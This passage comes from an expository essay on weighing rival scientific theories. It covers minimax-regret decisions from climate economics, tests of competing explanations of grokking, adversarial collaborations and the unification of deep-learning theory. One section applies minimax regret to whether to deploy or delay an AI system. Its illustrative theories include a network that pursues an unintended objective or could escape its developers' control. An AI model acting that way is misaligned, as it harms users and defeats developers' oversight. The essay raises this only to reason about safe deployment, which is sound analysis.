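The lower bound holds only if every theory in the range is still plausible. A refuted theory can make the range too wide, as the hot models may have done for global temperature.

### Minimax regret

Sometimes one action does better than another under every theory, so people can reject the worse one without agreeing on a theory. *Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust when models and experts* (2022) uses this test, called belief dominance, to compare investments in energy research. The choice is harder when each action does better under some theory, because the range of theories alone doesn't determine which action to take.

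For these, Manski recommends minimax regret. The regret of an action under a theory is the extra loss it causes compared with the best action under that theory:

regret(a, t) = L(a, t) − min_b L(b, t)

Here L(a, t) is the loss from action a if theory t is true, and the second term is the smallest loss that any available action b would have caused. The decision-maker finds each action's largest regret across the theories and takes the action whose largest regret is smallest. Under the maximin rule, the decision-maker instead compares actions only by their worst outcomes. An outcome can be terrible without causing any regret if every other action would have been at least as bad.

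In *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) applied the rule to six climate models, coupled to a simple model of the economy. They compared six policies, each of which would be best if a particular climate model were right. They calculated how far each policy would fall short under each model, and chose the one with the smallest worst shortfall. They concluded that governments can reach a single, nearly optimal decision about emissions without averaging the climate projections.

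The same economists later treated the discount rate as uncertain too. This rate sets how much less future costs count than present ones. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined the six models with seven rates from 1 to 7%. They compared the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, along with doing nothing, and repeated this for nine sets of assumptions about the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The minimax-regret policy was always one designed for a 2% discount rate and one of the three models that predict the most warming per tonne of carbon. In seven of the nine cases, it would keep peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive model were right.

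The rule favours strong action here because the possible mistakes are so unequal. In one example, with a discount rate of 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of all future world output and the best policy costs 0.51%, so the regret of doing nothing is about 0.3 percentage points. At a rate of 1%, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy costs 3.5%, so the regret is 38.5 percentage points.

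### Deploying or delaying an AI system

The same calculation works for theories of networks. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer has to decide whether to deploy an AI system now or delay it for more safety work. Deploying causes no loss if the network is a bundle of heuristics, because its mistakes are easy to spot and fix, or if it is a persona, which we assume has a good character. But if the network searches for ways to reach an unintended objective, deploying causes a loss of 8. Delaying causes a loss of 3 in every case, because users go without the system.

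| Theory | Loss from deploying | Loss from delaying | Regret of deploying | Regret of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Persona | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Search | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **Equal-weight average loss** | 2.67 | 3 | | |
| **Largest regret** | | | 5 | 3 |

The equal-weight average favours deploying, by 2.67 to 3. Minimax regret favours delaying, by 3 to 5.

The average depends on how people count theories. If the first two were counted as versions of one theory, the average loss from deploying would rise to 4 and the developer should delay. Minimax regret gives the same answer either way, because a copy of a theory can't change the largest regret. This is an advantage because researchers haven't agreed on how many separate theories there are.

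The developer may also be able to compromise by deploying the network to only some users. Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two treatments, minimax regret favours giving each treatment to some people. If the losses in the example were proportional to the number of users, deploying to three eighths of them would cut the largest regret from 3 to about 1.9. Proportional losses are a reasonable assumption for ordinary errors, but not for a network that could escape its developers' control, because it might do as much damage from a small trial as from a full deployment.

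### Which theories to admit

Now suppose someone proposes a fourth theory. Under this theory, the present system is safe, but further training makes networks harder to control, so the version released after a delay would be worse. Deploying now causes no loss, and delaying causes a loss of 6. The largest regret of delaying rises from 3 to 6, while that of deploying stays at 5, so minimax regret now favours deploying.

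The choice changed because the fourth theory implies a large loss from delay. Nobody has learned anything new about the search theory, and deploying is as dangerous under it as before. A theory's influence on minimax regret depends on the stakes it implies, and once it is in the set, its fit to the evidence makes no difference. A company that wanted to release its system could exploit this by proposing a theory on which delay is disastrous, and an opponent could propose one on which deployment is. Averaging can be exploited in the same way, but it can at least give a theory with little support a small weight. If partial release is possible, the problem is smaller, because the fourth theory would raise the recommended share of users from 38% to 55% instead of reversing the decision.

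Climate economists have tried adding a theory that most scientists reject. *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty* compares the climate components of three well-known economic models and adds a fourth that represents the views of climate denialists. In a simpler version by van der Ploeg (2017), taxing carbon leaves the world better off than not taxing it by 17% of a year's world output if the scientists are right, and worse off by 7% if the deniers are right. The largest regret is therefore 7% with the tax and 17% without it, so minimax regret still favours a tax. Including the doubtful theory did no harm here, but only because less was at stake if it was right.

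Researchers therefore need to settle the rules for admitting theories before anyone calculates the regrets. A sensible minimum is that a theory of networks gives a definite answer to the question, by steps that someone who doesn't believe the theory can repeat, and doesn't contradict established experiments. The losses need separate support, because a theory of training may imply that a later network will be harder to control, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow or what users would lose by waiting.

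Even with such rules, a theory is either included or excluded. Dominitz and Manski consider this too rigid and propose giving each theory a degree of membership, from 0 for impossible to 1, and multiplying its regrets by that number. In the example, a membership of 0.5 for the fourth theory would reduce its regret for delaying to 3, and the recommendation would return to delaying. With the other three theories at 1, the fourth reverses the decision only if its membership is above about 0.83. Unlike probabilities, memberships don't have to add up to 1, so raising one doesn't require lowering another.

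Dominitz and Manski also allow for the possibility that every listed theory is wrong. They point out that nothing justifies believing that one of the six climate models in the earlier studies is correct, and that those studies were too optimistic if warming could exceed all six forecasts. They therefore add a catch-all case with its own membership. Nobody knows the losses in that case, but people may be able to put limits on them. Suppose that deploying could be up to 20 worse than delaying in the catch-all case, and never better. With the four listed theories at full membership, a catch-all membership above 0.3 would switch the choice back to delaying. Someone who expected unpleasant surprises to come from delay would get the opposite result, so the method makes the disagreement explicit but does not settle it. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to put a number on the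 catch-all, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use memberships at all.

Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, deal with unlisted models by measuring how far they are from the listed ones. They score an action by

V(a) = min_p [ E_p(u(a)) + (1/λ) × min_θ R(p‖q_θ) ]

The first term is the expected benefit of action a if the possible outcomes have probabilities p, which can differ from those of every existing model. R measures the distance from p to a listed model q_θ, so the second term is a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest one. The action's score is the lowest total that any p produces. The constant λ represents how much the decision-maker fears that all the models are wrong. As it approaches zero, the penalty on unlisted possibilities grows so large that only the listed models count. When Ghirri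 and colleagues applied this to climate policy, more fear led to stricter limits on total emissions and less willingness to exceed a target temporarily. This shows what a government should do at a given level of caution, but the choice of that level is a matter of taste.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that refusing to state weights only hides them. In the example with three theories, delaying has the lower expected loss only if the probability of the search theory is above 3/8, because 8 × 3/8 = 3. A developer who delays is therefore acting as if the probability were at least that high. Minimax regret would recommend delaying even if the evidence made the search theory a million times less likely than the others, as long as that theory stayed in the set.

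Bayesians can answer some of the criticism of averages because they average losses rather than forecasts. If damage equals the square of warming, forecasts of 2°C and 4°C average 3°C, which gives a damage of 9, but the two damages average 10. Römer and colleagues found the best year to stop emitting CO2 under each of their 31 models separately, and the years ranged from 2050 to 2120. A planner who gave the models equal probability and averaged the consequences would stop by 2075, although stopping by then was best under only 30% of the models. Adding a preference for robustness led to more emission cuts, and weighting the models by past performance led to fewer.

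Manski replies that the hidden weights are not beliefs. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules chooses as if maximising an expected value under some set of probabilities. Manski accepts the theorem but argues that those probabilities describe the choices mathematically and need not correspond to anything in the world. Someone with no credible basis for a probability doesn't gain that basis by learning which number would fit their decision. He concedes that when no action is best under every theory, the chosen action can be called reasonable but not optimal.

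Ghirri and colleagues raise a related difficulty for Bayesians. If all the listed models may be wrong, a model's probability is at best the probability that it is the closest approximation, not that it is correct. They see no reason to expect anyone to have a precise figure for that either.

Manski's answer works when there is nothing to rank the theories by. It works less well when there is some evidence but not enough to exclude a theory, because ordinary minimax regret then treats a barely credible theory like a well-supported one. Memberships reduce this problem, but people must again supply numbers that they may not be able to justify. In the example, a developer could avoid some of the difficulty by publishing the losses under each theory and the probability at which the decision changes, 3/8. Someone unsure whether the search theory's probability is 5% or 20% would still know that,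 on these losses, they should deploy.

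## Testing rival theories until some fail

Performance weights and minimax regret both keep every theory on the list. Researchers can also shorten the list by finding an experiment for which the theories predict different results, running it, and dropping the theories that predicted the wrong result.

### Strong inference

The biophysicist John Platt made the classic case for eliminating rival theories by experiment in "Strong Inference" (*Science*, 1964). He argued that a few fields, such as molecular biology, were advancing much faster than others because of how their researchers worked. They listed several competing hypotheses, designed an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, got a clean result, and repeated the process with the remaining hypotheses. Platt suggested asking anyone who presents a theory what experiment could disprove it. He also borrowed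 a point from the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, that scientists with a single hypothesis grow attached to it and that considering several helps prevent this.

An experiment can help researchers choose between rival theories only if the theories predict different results. If one theory assigns a result a probability of 90% and its rival assigns it 10%, observing that result multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine. Three independent results of this kind multiply the odds by 729. If both theories assign the result a probability of 90%, the odds do not change, however often researchers repeat the experiment and get that result.

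Unlike climate scientists, who have only one Earth, AI researchers can rerun the system they want to explain. Simon and colleagues point out that experiments on networks are unusually easy to design and replicate, because nothing about the learning process is hidden. A researcher can train a network twice from the same starting weights, changing one thing between runs, or save a half-trained copy and continue it in several ways. Nobody can do this with a brain, a contrast that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also draws. Small experiments also take little computing power. One of the training runs below completed 400,000 steps in about ten minutes on a laptop.

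### Four explanations of grokking

Grokking is a good test of Platt's method because researchers can produce it in minutes and have proposed many explanations for it. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022. The usual task is modular addition. With a modulus of 97, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs. After 1,000 steps it got all of those right, but only about 20% of the others. Its accuracy on the others stayed low for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000.

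Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer that had grokked a similar task and found that it added the numbers using trigonometry. The puzzle is why a network that already gets every training example right goes on to learn such a method, and why this takes so long.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two circuits compete, one that memorises the training examples and one that works out the answer by a general method. Once both get the training examples right, the network can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the circuit that gets more confidence out of the same total weight. Varma and colleagues call this circuit the more efficient one. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so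 it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit needs the same total weight for any number of examples. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a shift between the two regimes of learning dynamics. The network starts in the lazy regime and fits the training data with whatever features its random starting weights provide. Much later, its weights move far enough to build new features, and it generalises only then. In the paper's main example, the network learns a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs roughly D² examples, and a network that learns features needs roughly D. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples against 100. With a number of examples between these two, a network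 can generalise only after it has left the lazy regime.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the problem to the computer's arithmetic. A network gives each possible answer a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Once the network has every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same number. This changes none of its answers, but Prieto and colleagues found that most of the gradient goes into this scaling, which delays useful learning. The scaling can also stop learning altogether. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so a wrong answer whose score is about 16 below the right one's adds nothing to the softmax sum. When this happens to every wrong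 answer, the computer calculates a probability of exactly 1 for the right answer and a loss of exactly 0, and the gradient for the right answer disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

A fourth group of explanations treats grokking as a phase transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculate which weights are most probable once training has settled down. As the amount of data grows, a new state suddenly becomes possible in which some neurons have specialised in the pattern and others have not, much as droplets coexist with vapour when water condenses. Their calculation concerns the end of training, so it does not give the length of the delay, and their main approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable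 Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the delay occurs because the network gets stuck in a poor state, as supercooled water stays liquid below freezing, until random noise in training pushes it over a barrier.

All four explanations can account for the basic curve, so another example of it would not separate them. But each makes a prediction of its own that could fail:

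| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | A network that has grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples |
| Lazy to rich | Scaling down the network's output will remove the delay, even with the same starting weights |
| Softmax collapse | A change to the softmax alone will let a network grok without weight decay |
| Escape by noise | The logarithm of the delay will rise in proportion to the number of examples per step divided by the step size |

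### What the experiments found

Varma and colleagues tested the first prediction by training networks on the full set of sums and then continuing on a small part of it. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As they had predicted, the critical number was the same for every strength of weight decay. Their theory also allowed for networks that stop halfway when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly did so, including one that settled at an accuracy of 83%. They knew of no earlier report of either behaviour, so these results are better evidence for the theory than a good fit to already known results would be.

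However, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights were growing. This refutes the claim that grokking always depends on weight decay or on shrinking weights. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged reports of such cases, and suggested that some other tendency of training might favour efficient circuits in the same way. That may be true, but it needs its own test. For now, their explanation is well supported only for training with weight decay.

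Kumar and colleagues' own prediction succeeded in several settings. By changing only the scale of the output, they could lengthen or remove the delay, both in a network that recognised handwritten digits and in a transformer like Nanda's. They could also explain why earlier researchers had found grokking in networks with large starting weights, since large weights make a network lazy. Their conclusion that their results "subsume past work on grokking" was too strong, because *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. A linear method can't learn new features, so a shift to feature learning can't be the cause there. Kumar and colleagues also left open why deeper networks usually do need weight decay.

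Prieto and colleagues answered that convincingly. They trained a network without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 113, and with the ordinary softmax it never did better than chance on the rest. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows in proportion to the scores instead of exponentially, the network grokked, again while its weights grew. With the ordinary softmax, the collapse came later when they calculated it with more digits and sooner when they used fewer. When they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, the delay disappeared, and one network reached full accuracy on new examples within 400 steps.

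On this account, weight decay helps mainly by pulling the weights back from the direction in which they would otherwise keep growing. Kumar and colleagues' shallow networks did not need it because they were trained with squared error, which rises again when a score overshoots its target. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains an important part of the delay, so their theory adds to Kumar's more than it competes with it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the lazy-to-rich explanation with weight decay more formally. In its analysis, training first moves quickly to a lazy solution, and weight decay then slowly moves it to a rich one. The paper also cautiously claims that no regression task is known to grok without weight decay, although Kumar and colleagues had reported one. This conflict may partly be about how large a gap counts as grokking.

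The evidence on phase transitions is more mixed. True phase transitions get sharper as a system gets larger. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by treating the modulus as the size of the system. A transition fitted their data much better than a smooth change did, with a gap of 16.8 in the usual statistical score, or a relative likelihood of about 4,000 to 1. They could not tell what type of transition it was, so Rubin and colleagues' claim about the type remains open. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Zhang and colleagues searched for the barrier that Rubin's group had proposed and did not find one.

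Ersoy and Wiesner tested their own version on a linear network with only 170 weights. The escape times closely followed the predicted line. But the researchers had deliberately placed the network in the poor state, where it stayed for about 5,500 passes through the data. The same network solved the task in about 10 passes from an ordinary random start. They showed that this kind of trap can cause a delay, but not that ordinary training leads networks into it.

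Some experiments also show how readily a supposedly decisive result can mislead. Manir and Rupa compared two versions of the nonlinear step in a network's layers, called GELU and ReLU. With one choice of width, step size and weight decay, two of the five ReLU networks grokked and none of the five GELU networks did. With another choice, all ten grokked, and the GELU networks did so more than four times as fast. Five further networks differed only in their random starting weights. Four grokked after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had still not grokked after 400,000. A researcher who ran each condition once could easily have eliminated the wrong theory. This variation also weakens Hubinger's use of grokking as evidence that similar training runs converge, at least over any fixed length of training.

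The same curve can also have different causes. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers had to answer questions by combining two facts. One transformer improved late and suddenly, as in grokking, but it did not work out the intermediate fact to reach its answer, and it was worse at transferring what it had learned. Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that the word "grokking" covers several mechanisms. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, which found that support for the existing explanations varies with the task, the type of network and the training settings.

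After three years of experiments, researchers have refuted some general claims but have not eliminated any of the four explanations. One reason is that most of the explanations describe a possible cause of grokking. A case with a different cause shows that such an explanation doesn't apply everywhere but doesn't refute it, so Platt's method needs theories that specify in advance when they apply.

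### Is the puzzle worth solving?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that developing competing explanations of grokking is a good use of researchers' time. Grokking appears mostly in small arithmetic tasks and fades as the training set grows. Researchers have had to start from unusually large weights to produce it with images. People who train large AI systems don't have to deal with it, so explaining it may have little practical use.

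A spoof illustrates the danger of judging a theory only by whether it fits published results. The number of primes among a network's rounded weights closely tracks its accuracy on new data during grokking. The same count also tracks double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. One could invent an explanation involving hidden arithmetic symmetries that fits the published curves, but it wouldn't help anyone train a better network.

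Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying such puzzles, because the experiments take few resources and a strange case can expose a mistake in a general theory. But they want researchers to prefer explanations that apply beyond the original puzzle and, when two explanations are equally accurate, to ask which is more useful. They count Prieto's more stable softmax as a useful product of research on grokking. They also recommend registering hypotheses in advance, publishing negative results and comparing rival explanations directly, which they think researchers seldom do.

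An experiment could quickly refute their spoof, which makes it a good example of why Platt's method is useful. If primes caused generalisation, adjusting the weights slightly to create more of them should improve accuracy, and presumably it would not. Varma's and Prieto's explanations have survived interventions of that sort. On how rare grokking is, Prieto and colleagues cite work that found similar transitions in vision and language tasks.

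Usefulness is a reasonable standard, but alignment researchers need a broader version of it than engineers do. They want to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared in practice, so a phenomenon can matter to them even if it never causes problems for anyone training networks today. Grokking is useful to them as an example of a network that changes greatly in how it works without the change showing in its performance on the training data.

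### When the rivals design the experiment

In the grokking studies, each team mostly chose experiments that tested its own explanation. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest such collaborations, testing two theories of consciousness, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

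One was the neuronal version of global workspace theory, which predicts that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps broadcast whatever a person is conscious of. The other, integrated information theory, holds that consciousness is the degree to which a system's parts form a single causal whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the brain. Researchers committed to neither theory showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

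| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | At the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | The kind of picture in both, but its orientation only at the back |
| When is the activity present? | At the back, for as long as the picture is visible | In the prefrontal cortex, in a burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back; generally no second burst |
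| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and back |

Both theories failed at least one prediction that their own supporters had approved, but neither camp gave up its theory. Each prediction also relied on further assumptions, such as which brain areas are responsible and what the instruments can detect, and a defender could blame those instead. The electrodes covered only part of the back of the brain, so they might have missed the synchrony. The participants had little reason to care when a picture vanished, so perhaps no second burst should have followed. The experiment also did not test integrated information theory's central claim, that consciousness is identical to integrated information, because the predictions concerned only where and when brain activity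 would occur.

The exercise still left both sides with a specific failure to explain, and neither can say that its opponents invented the prediction. Supporters of rival theories of networks could get more out of the same format because they could check many of the further assumptions directly. They can record every activation in a network, whereas electrodes miss some of the activity in a brain. They would still have to agree on what to look for. If a theory predicts that a network has a goal, for example, its supporters and critics need to settle beforehand which activations or behaviour would show that the network has none.

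### The cost of dropping a theory too early

Elimination can also remove a correct theory. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a medical example in "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010). Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers turned to excess acid as the explanation. The study had used a stain that does not show the bacteria well. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the bacteria were there, and they later received a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

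Zollman studied the problem by simulating scientists who choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know, use the one that looks better, and share their results. Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. In ten trials, the new treatment will succeed four times or fewer about 17% of the time. If everyone sees those ten trials and switches back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that a community is more likely to settle on the better method if its members see only some of one another's results, or if they start out with strong opinions and are slow to change them. But diversity helped most when it was temporary, and in communities with both features the disagreement lasted too long.

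Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated how a change of theory spreads, using a dispute from the history of chemistry. Under the phlogiston theory, burning things release a substance and should get lighter, while under the oxygen theory they take one up and should get heavier. The evidence favoured phlogiston for 80 rounds and oxygen after that. Of the 24 simulated scientists, 4 saw the new evidence clearly and the other 20 saw it only faintly. When the scientists told one another which theory they favoured, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only their beliefs about the measurements under each theory, the 20 did not reach that level of certainty within 600 rounds.

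Hallgren and colleagues conclude that scientists, and AI systems that assist them, should be able to keep rival theories side by side. But in their simulation, both theories always stay available and nobody chooses which experiment to do. They acknowledge that it therefore doesn't test whether an unpopular theory is worth keeping. The lack of choice probably also explains an apparent conflict with Zollman. In Hallgren's simulation, the new theory spread faster when all the scientists were in contact with one another. They kept receiving evidence whatever they believed, so a well-connected group could not cut itself off from the data. Real researchers choose their experiments, so Zollman's warning is more relevant to them.

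The history of chemistry also includes a real case in which keeping rival theories helped. When an electric current passes through water, hydrogen appears at one electrode and oxygen at the other, several centimetres away. If the current were splitting individual molecules, both gases should come from the same place. Nineteenth-century chemists had several incompatible explanations and did not insist on choosing one. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang argues that this was wise, because Svante Arrhenius later solved the problem with ideas from three rival systems. Other fields have done very well with a single approach, as physics did with Newtonian mechanics. Pursuing several approaches makes most sense when each uncovers a different part of the useful evidence, as seems to be true of grokking.

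Diversity also has a drawback that is particularly serious in alignment. If researchers can choose different problems as well as different theories, many will drift towards the easier problems, and the hard one may still be unsolved when somebody needs the answer. It therefore seems better to keep several theories of the same problem than to let each group define a problem that suits its theory.

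How much to trust a theory and how many people should work on it are separate decisions. A theory that fails a fair test should immediately lose influence over predictions and safeguards, but it can keep a few researchers for some time, especially if a faulty measurement might have caused the failure. Rechecking a failed theory is easier for neural networks than for a disease such as ulcers. If researchers save the weights and training data, anyone with a better measurement can later repeat the original test on exactly the same network.

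## Whether the theories are rivals or parts of one theory

An experiment can eliminate one theory in favour of another only if the two compete. A chemist's account of why bread rises doesn't compete with an economist's account of why it becomes more expensive, so nobody would try to choose between them. If theories of neural networks are related in this way, researchers should fit them together, and an ensemble of them would mostly be a collection of answers to different questions.

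### The case for one theory

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued from five lines of evidence that a single theory of deep learning is emerging. They call the existing approaches "essentially all complementary", because each either already aims at a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one.

The first is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several layers of weights but leaves out the nonlinear step. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with simple inputs and suitable starting weights, such a network learns the separate patterns in its data independently. With two layers, the learned strength a of a pattern grows according to

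da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the pattern's strength in the data and t is training time. If a starts at 0.01, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 0.75 and a pattern of strength 1 only at time 2.3. It therefore learns in stages, strongest pattern first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

The second line of evidence is that networks become simpler to describe when they are very large, as in the kernel and feature-learning limits. The third is that some overall measurements follow simple laws. The loss of a large network falls as a power of its size, its data or the computing power used in training. When each training step uses the whole dataset, the sharpness of the loss, meaning its steepest curvature around the current weights, rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the step size (200 for a step size of 0.01).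 Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Theorists have a good account of why sharpness levels off there, but for realistic networks they still can't explain quantitatively why it rises.

The fourth line concerns hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Some of them have overlapping effects. If a developer doubles both the step size and the number of examples per step, and halves the number of steps, a basic training run hardly changes. The fifth is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision networks become more similar as the networks improve.

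Simon and colleagues think singular learning theory has the same goal as their own programme, learning mechanics, but uses different mathematical tools. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to establish what a feature means, while interpretability is still mostly qualitative. Learning mechanics might help interpretability by showing when features correspond to directions in activation space, and interpretability has already given theorists specific things to explain, such as the trigonometric method that networks use for modular addition. Simon and colleagues add a third level, similar to psychology, for a network's personality and goals. The search and persona accounts would belong there.

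This is a reasonable description of how the fields could cooperate, but it mostly concerns their aims. Two research programmes can help each other and still make claims that can't both be true. The paper's five lines of evidence were also chosen partly for their common style, so it is not surprising that they fit together well. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds the work, Jamie Simon recalled that the five lines began as advice for newcomers, drawn up at a retreat, before the group recast them as evidence. Daniel Kunin added that the paper leaves out other approaches and that the five it includes all have a physics-inspired flavour.

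### Two limits of one family

The kernel and feature-learning limits are the clearest success for unification. They look like opposites, since the features inside the network stay the same in one and change in the other. But Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that both belong to one family of training set-ups. Members of the family differ only in how three things depend on the width n, the number of neurons in a layer:

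- each layer's weights carry a multiplier n^(−a)
- the adjustable part of each weight starts with a typical size of n^(−b)
- the step size is η × n^(−c)

The numbers a and b can differ between layers, but a network with one hidden layer is enough to show what they do. Its output is the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by an output weight. A typical output weight is 1/√n under the kernel scaling and 1/n under the feature-learning scaling, which also uses a step size n times larger.

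In one training step, a neuron's activation changes roughly in proportion to its output weight times the step size. Under the kernel scaling the change is about 1/√n. The neuron's effect on the output is that change times its output weight, or 1/n. These effects all push the output in the same direction, so n of them add up to about 1. Under the feature-learning scaling, the activation changes by about n × 1/n = 1. Its effect on the output is again 1/n, and the total is again about 1. For a network with 10,000 neurons:

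| Quantity | Kernel scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Typical output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in one activation after a step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output after a step | 1 | 1 |

The two networks' outputs change equally fast, but under the kernel scaling each neuron changes so little that it still responds to the same things as before. In very wide networks with this scaling, the similarity between the activations for any two inputs stays close to its random starting value throughout training, whereas under the other scaling it changes.

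Developers of language networks first train them on a huge body of text and then adapt them to particular tasks. In the kernel limit, the first stage would be useless for most such adaptation because it leaves the features unchanged. Yang and Hu call this a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as an account of real networks. They also calculated both limits for Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the cities separated from the states, and finite networks came closer to that result as they got wider.

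Each scaling in the family has an exponent, r, such that activations in the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r) during training, where n is the network's width. If r is negative, the activations blow up as the network gets wider. If r is 0, the network learns features, and if r is positive, it approaches a kernel limit. Yang and Hu proved that every stable scaling in which the output changes at all leads to exactly one of two limits, the feature-learning limit or the kernel limit. The proof covers certain smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive training methods, which adjust the step for each weight, although the counterpart of the kernel limit is then no longer linear.

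So the two theories do not contradict each other mathematically. They describe different scalings, and r determines which one applies. For a particular finite network, though, they are still competing approximations. If r is 0.01 and the network has 10,000 neurons, the theorem puts the scaling in the kernel group, but n^(−r) is still 0.91, so the activations change almost as much as if r were 0. Researchers have to measure how much the features of such a network change.

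Using either limit also depends on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the belief that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a coarse weather grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get any other way. Depth is less settled than width. Theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. The two choices lead to different solutions in realistic transformers, and it isn't clear which limit matters more.

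The family also leaves some theories out. One is the kernel theory with correction terms added for the movement of the weights, an obvious way to improve it. Yang and Hu show that the corrected theory's dynamics are not the infinite-width limit of any scaling in the family. They also note that in the feature-learning limit the trained function no longer depends on the random starting weights, which they consider incompatible with a Bayesian perspective. Singular learning theory is Bayesian, so combining it with the feature-learning limit is not straightforward. But Simon and colleagues cite Bayesian work that describes feature learning in networks of large but finite width, so the conflict may come from taking the width to infinity.

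### Why the best learning rate carries over

The same analysis solved a practical problem. Developers must choose a step size, which they call the learning rate, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. Trying many values on a very large network takes too much computation, and the best value for a small network often fails on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a follow-up by Yang, Hu and others, traces the failure to the scaling.

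The same difficulty arises with a sum of random numbers. If n numbers each have a typical size of 1 and are equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum has a typical size of √n. To get a result of typical size about 2, the best constant c to multiply the sum by is 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 10,000. Someone who used 0.2 for the larger problem would get results ten times too big. But if they wrote c as α/√n, the best α would be 2 in both cases, and they could find it on the small problem.

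In a network, each layer needs its own correction. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is f(x) = (v·u)x. Here u and v are lists of n weights, and v·u is the sum of their products. Under the standard scaling, the entries of u have typical size 1 and those of v have typical size 1/√n. After one step with a learning rate of 1, v has gained θu and u has gained θv, where θ depends on the error. The output is then

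f(x) = (v·u + θ u·u + θ v·v + θ² u·v) x

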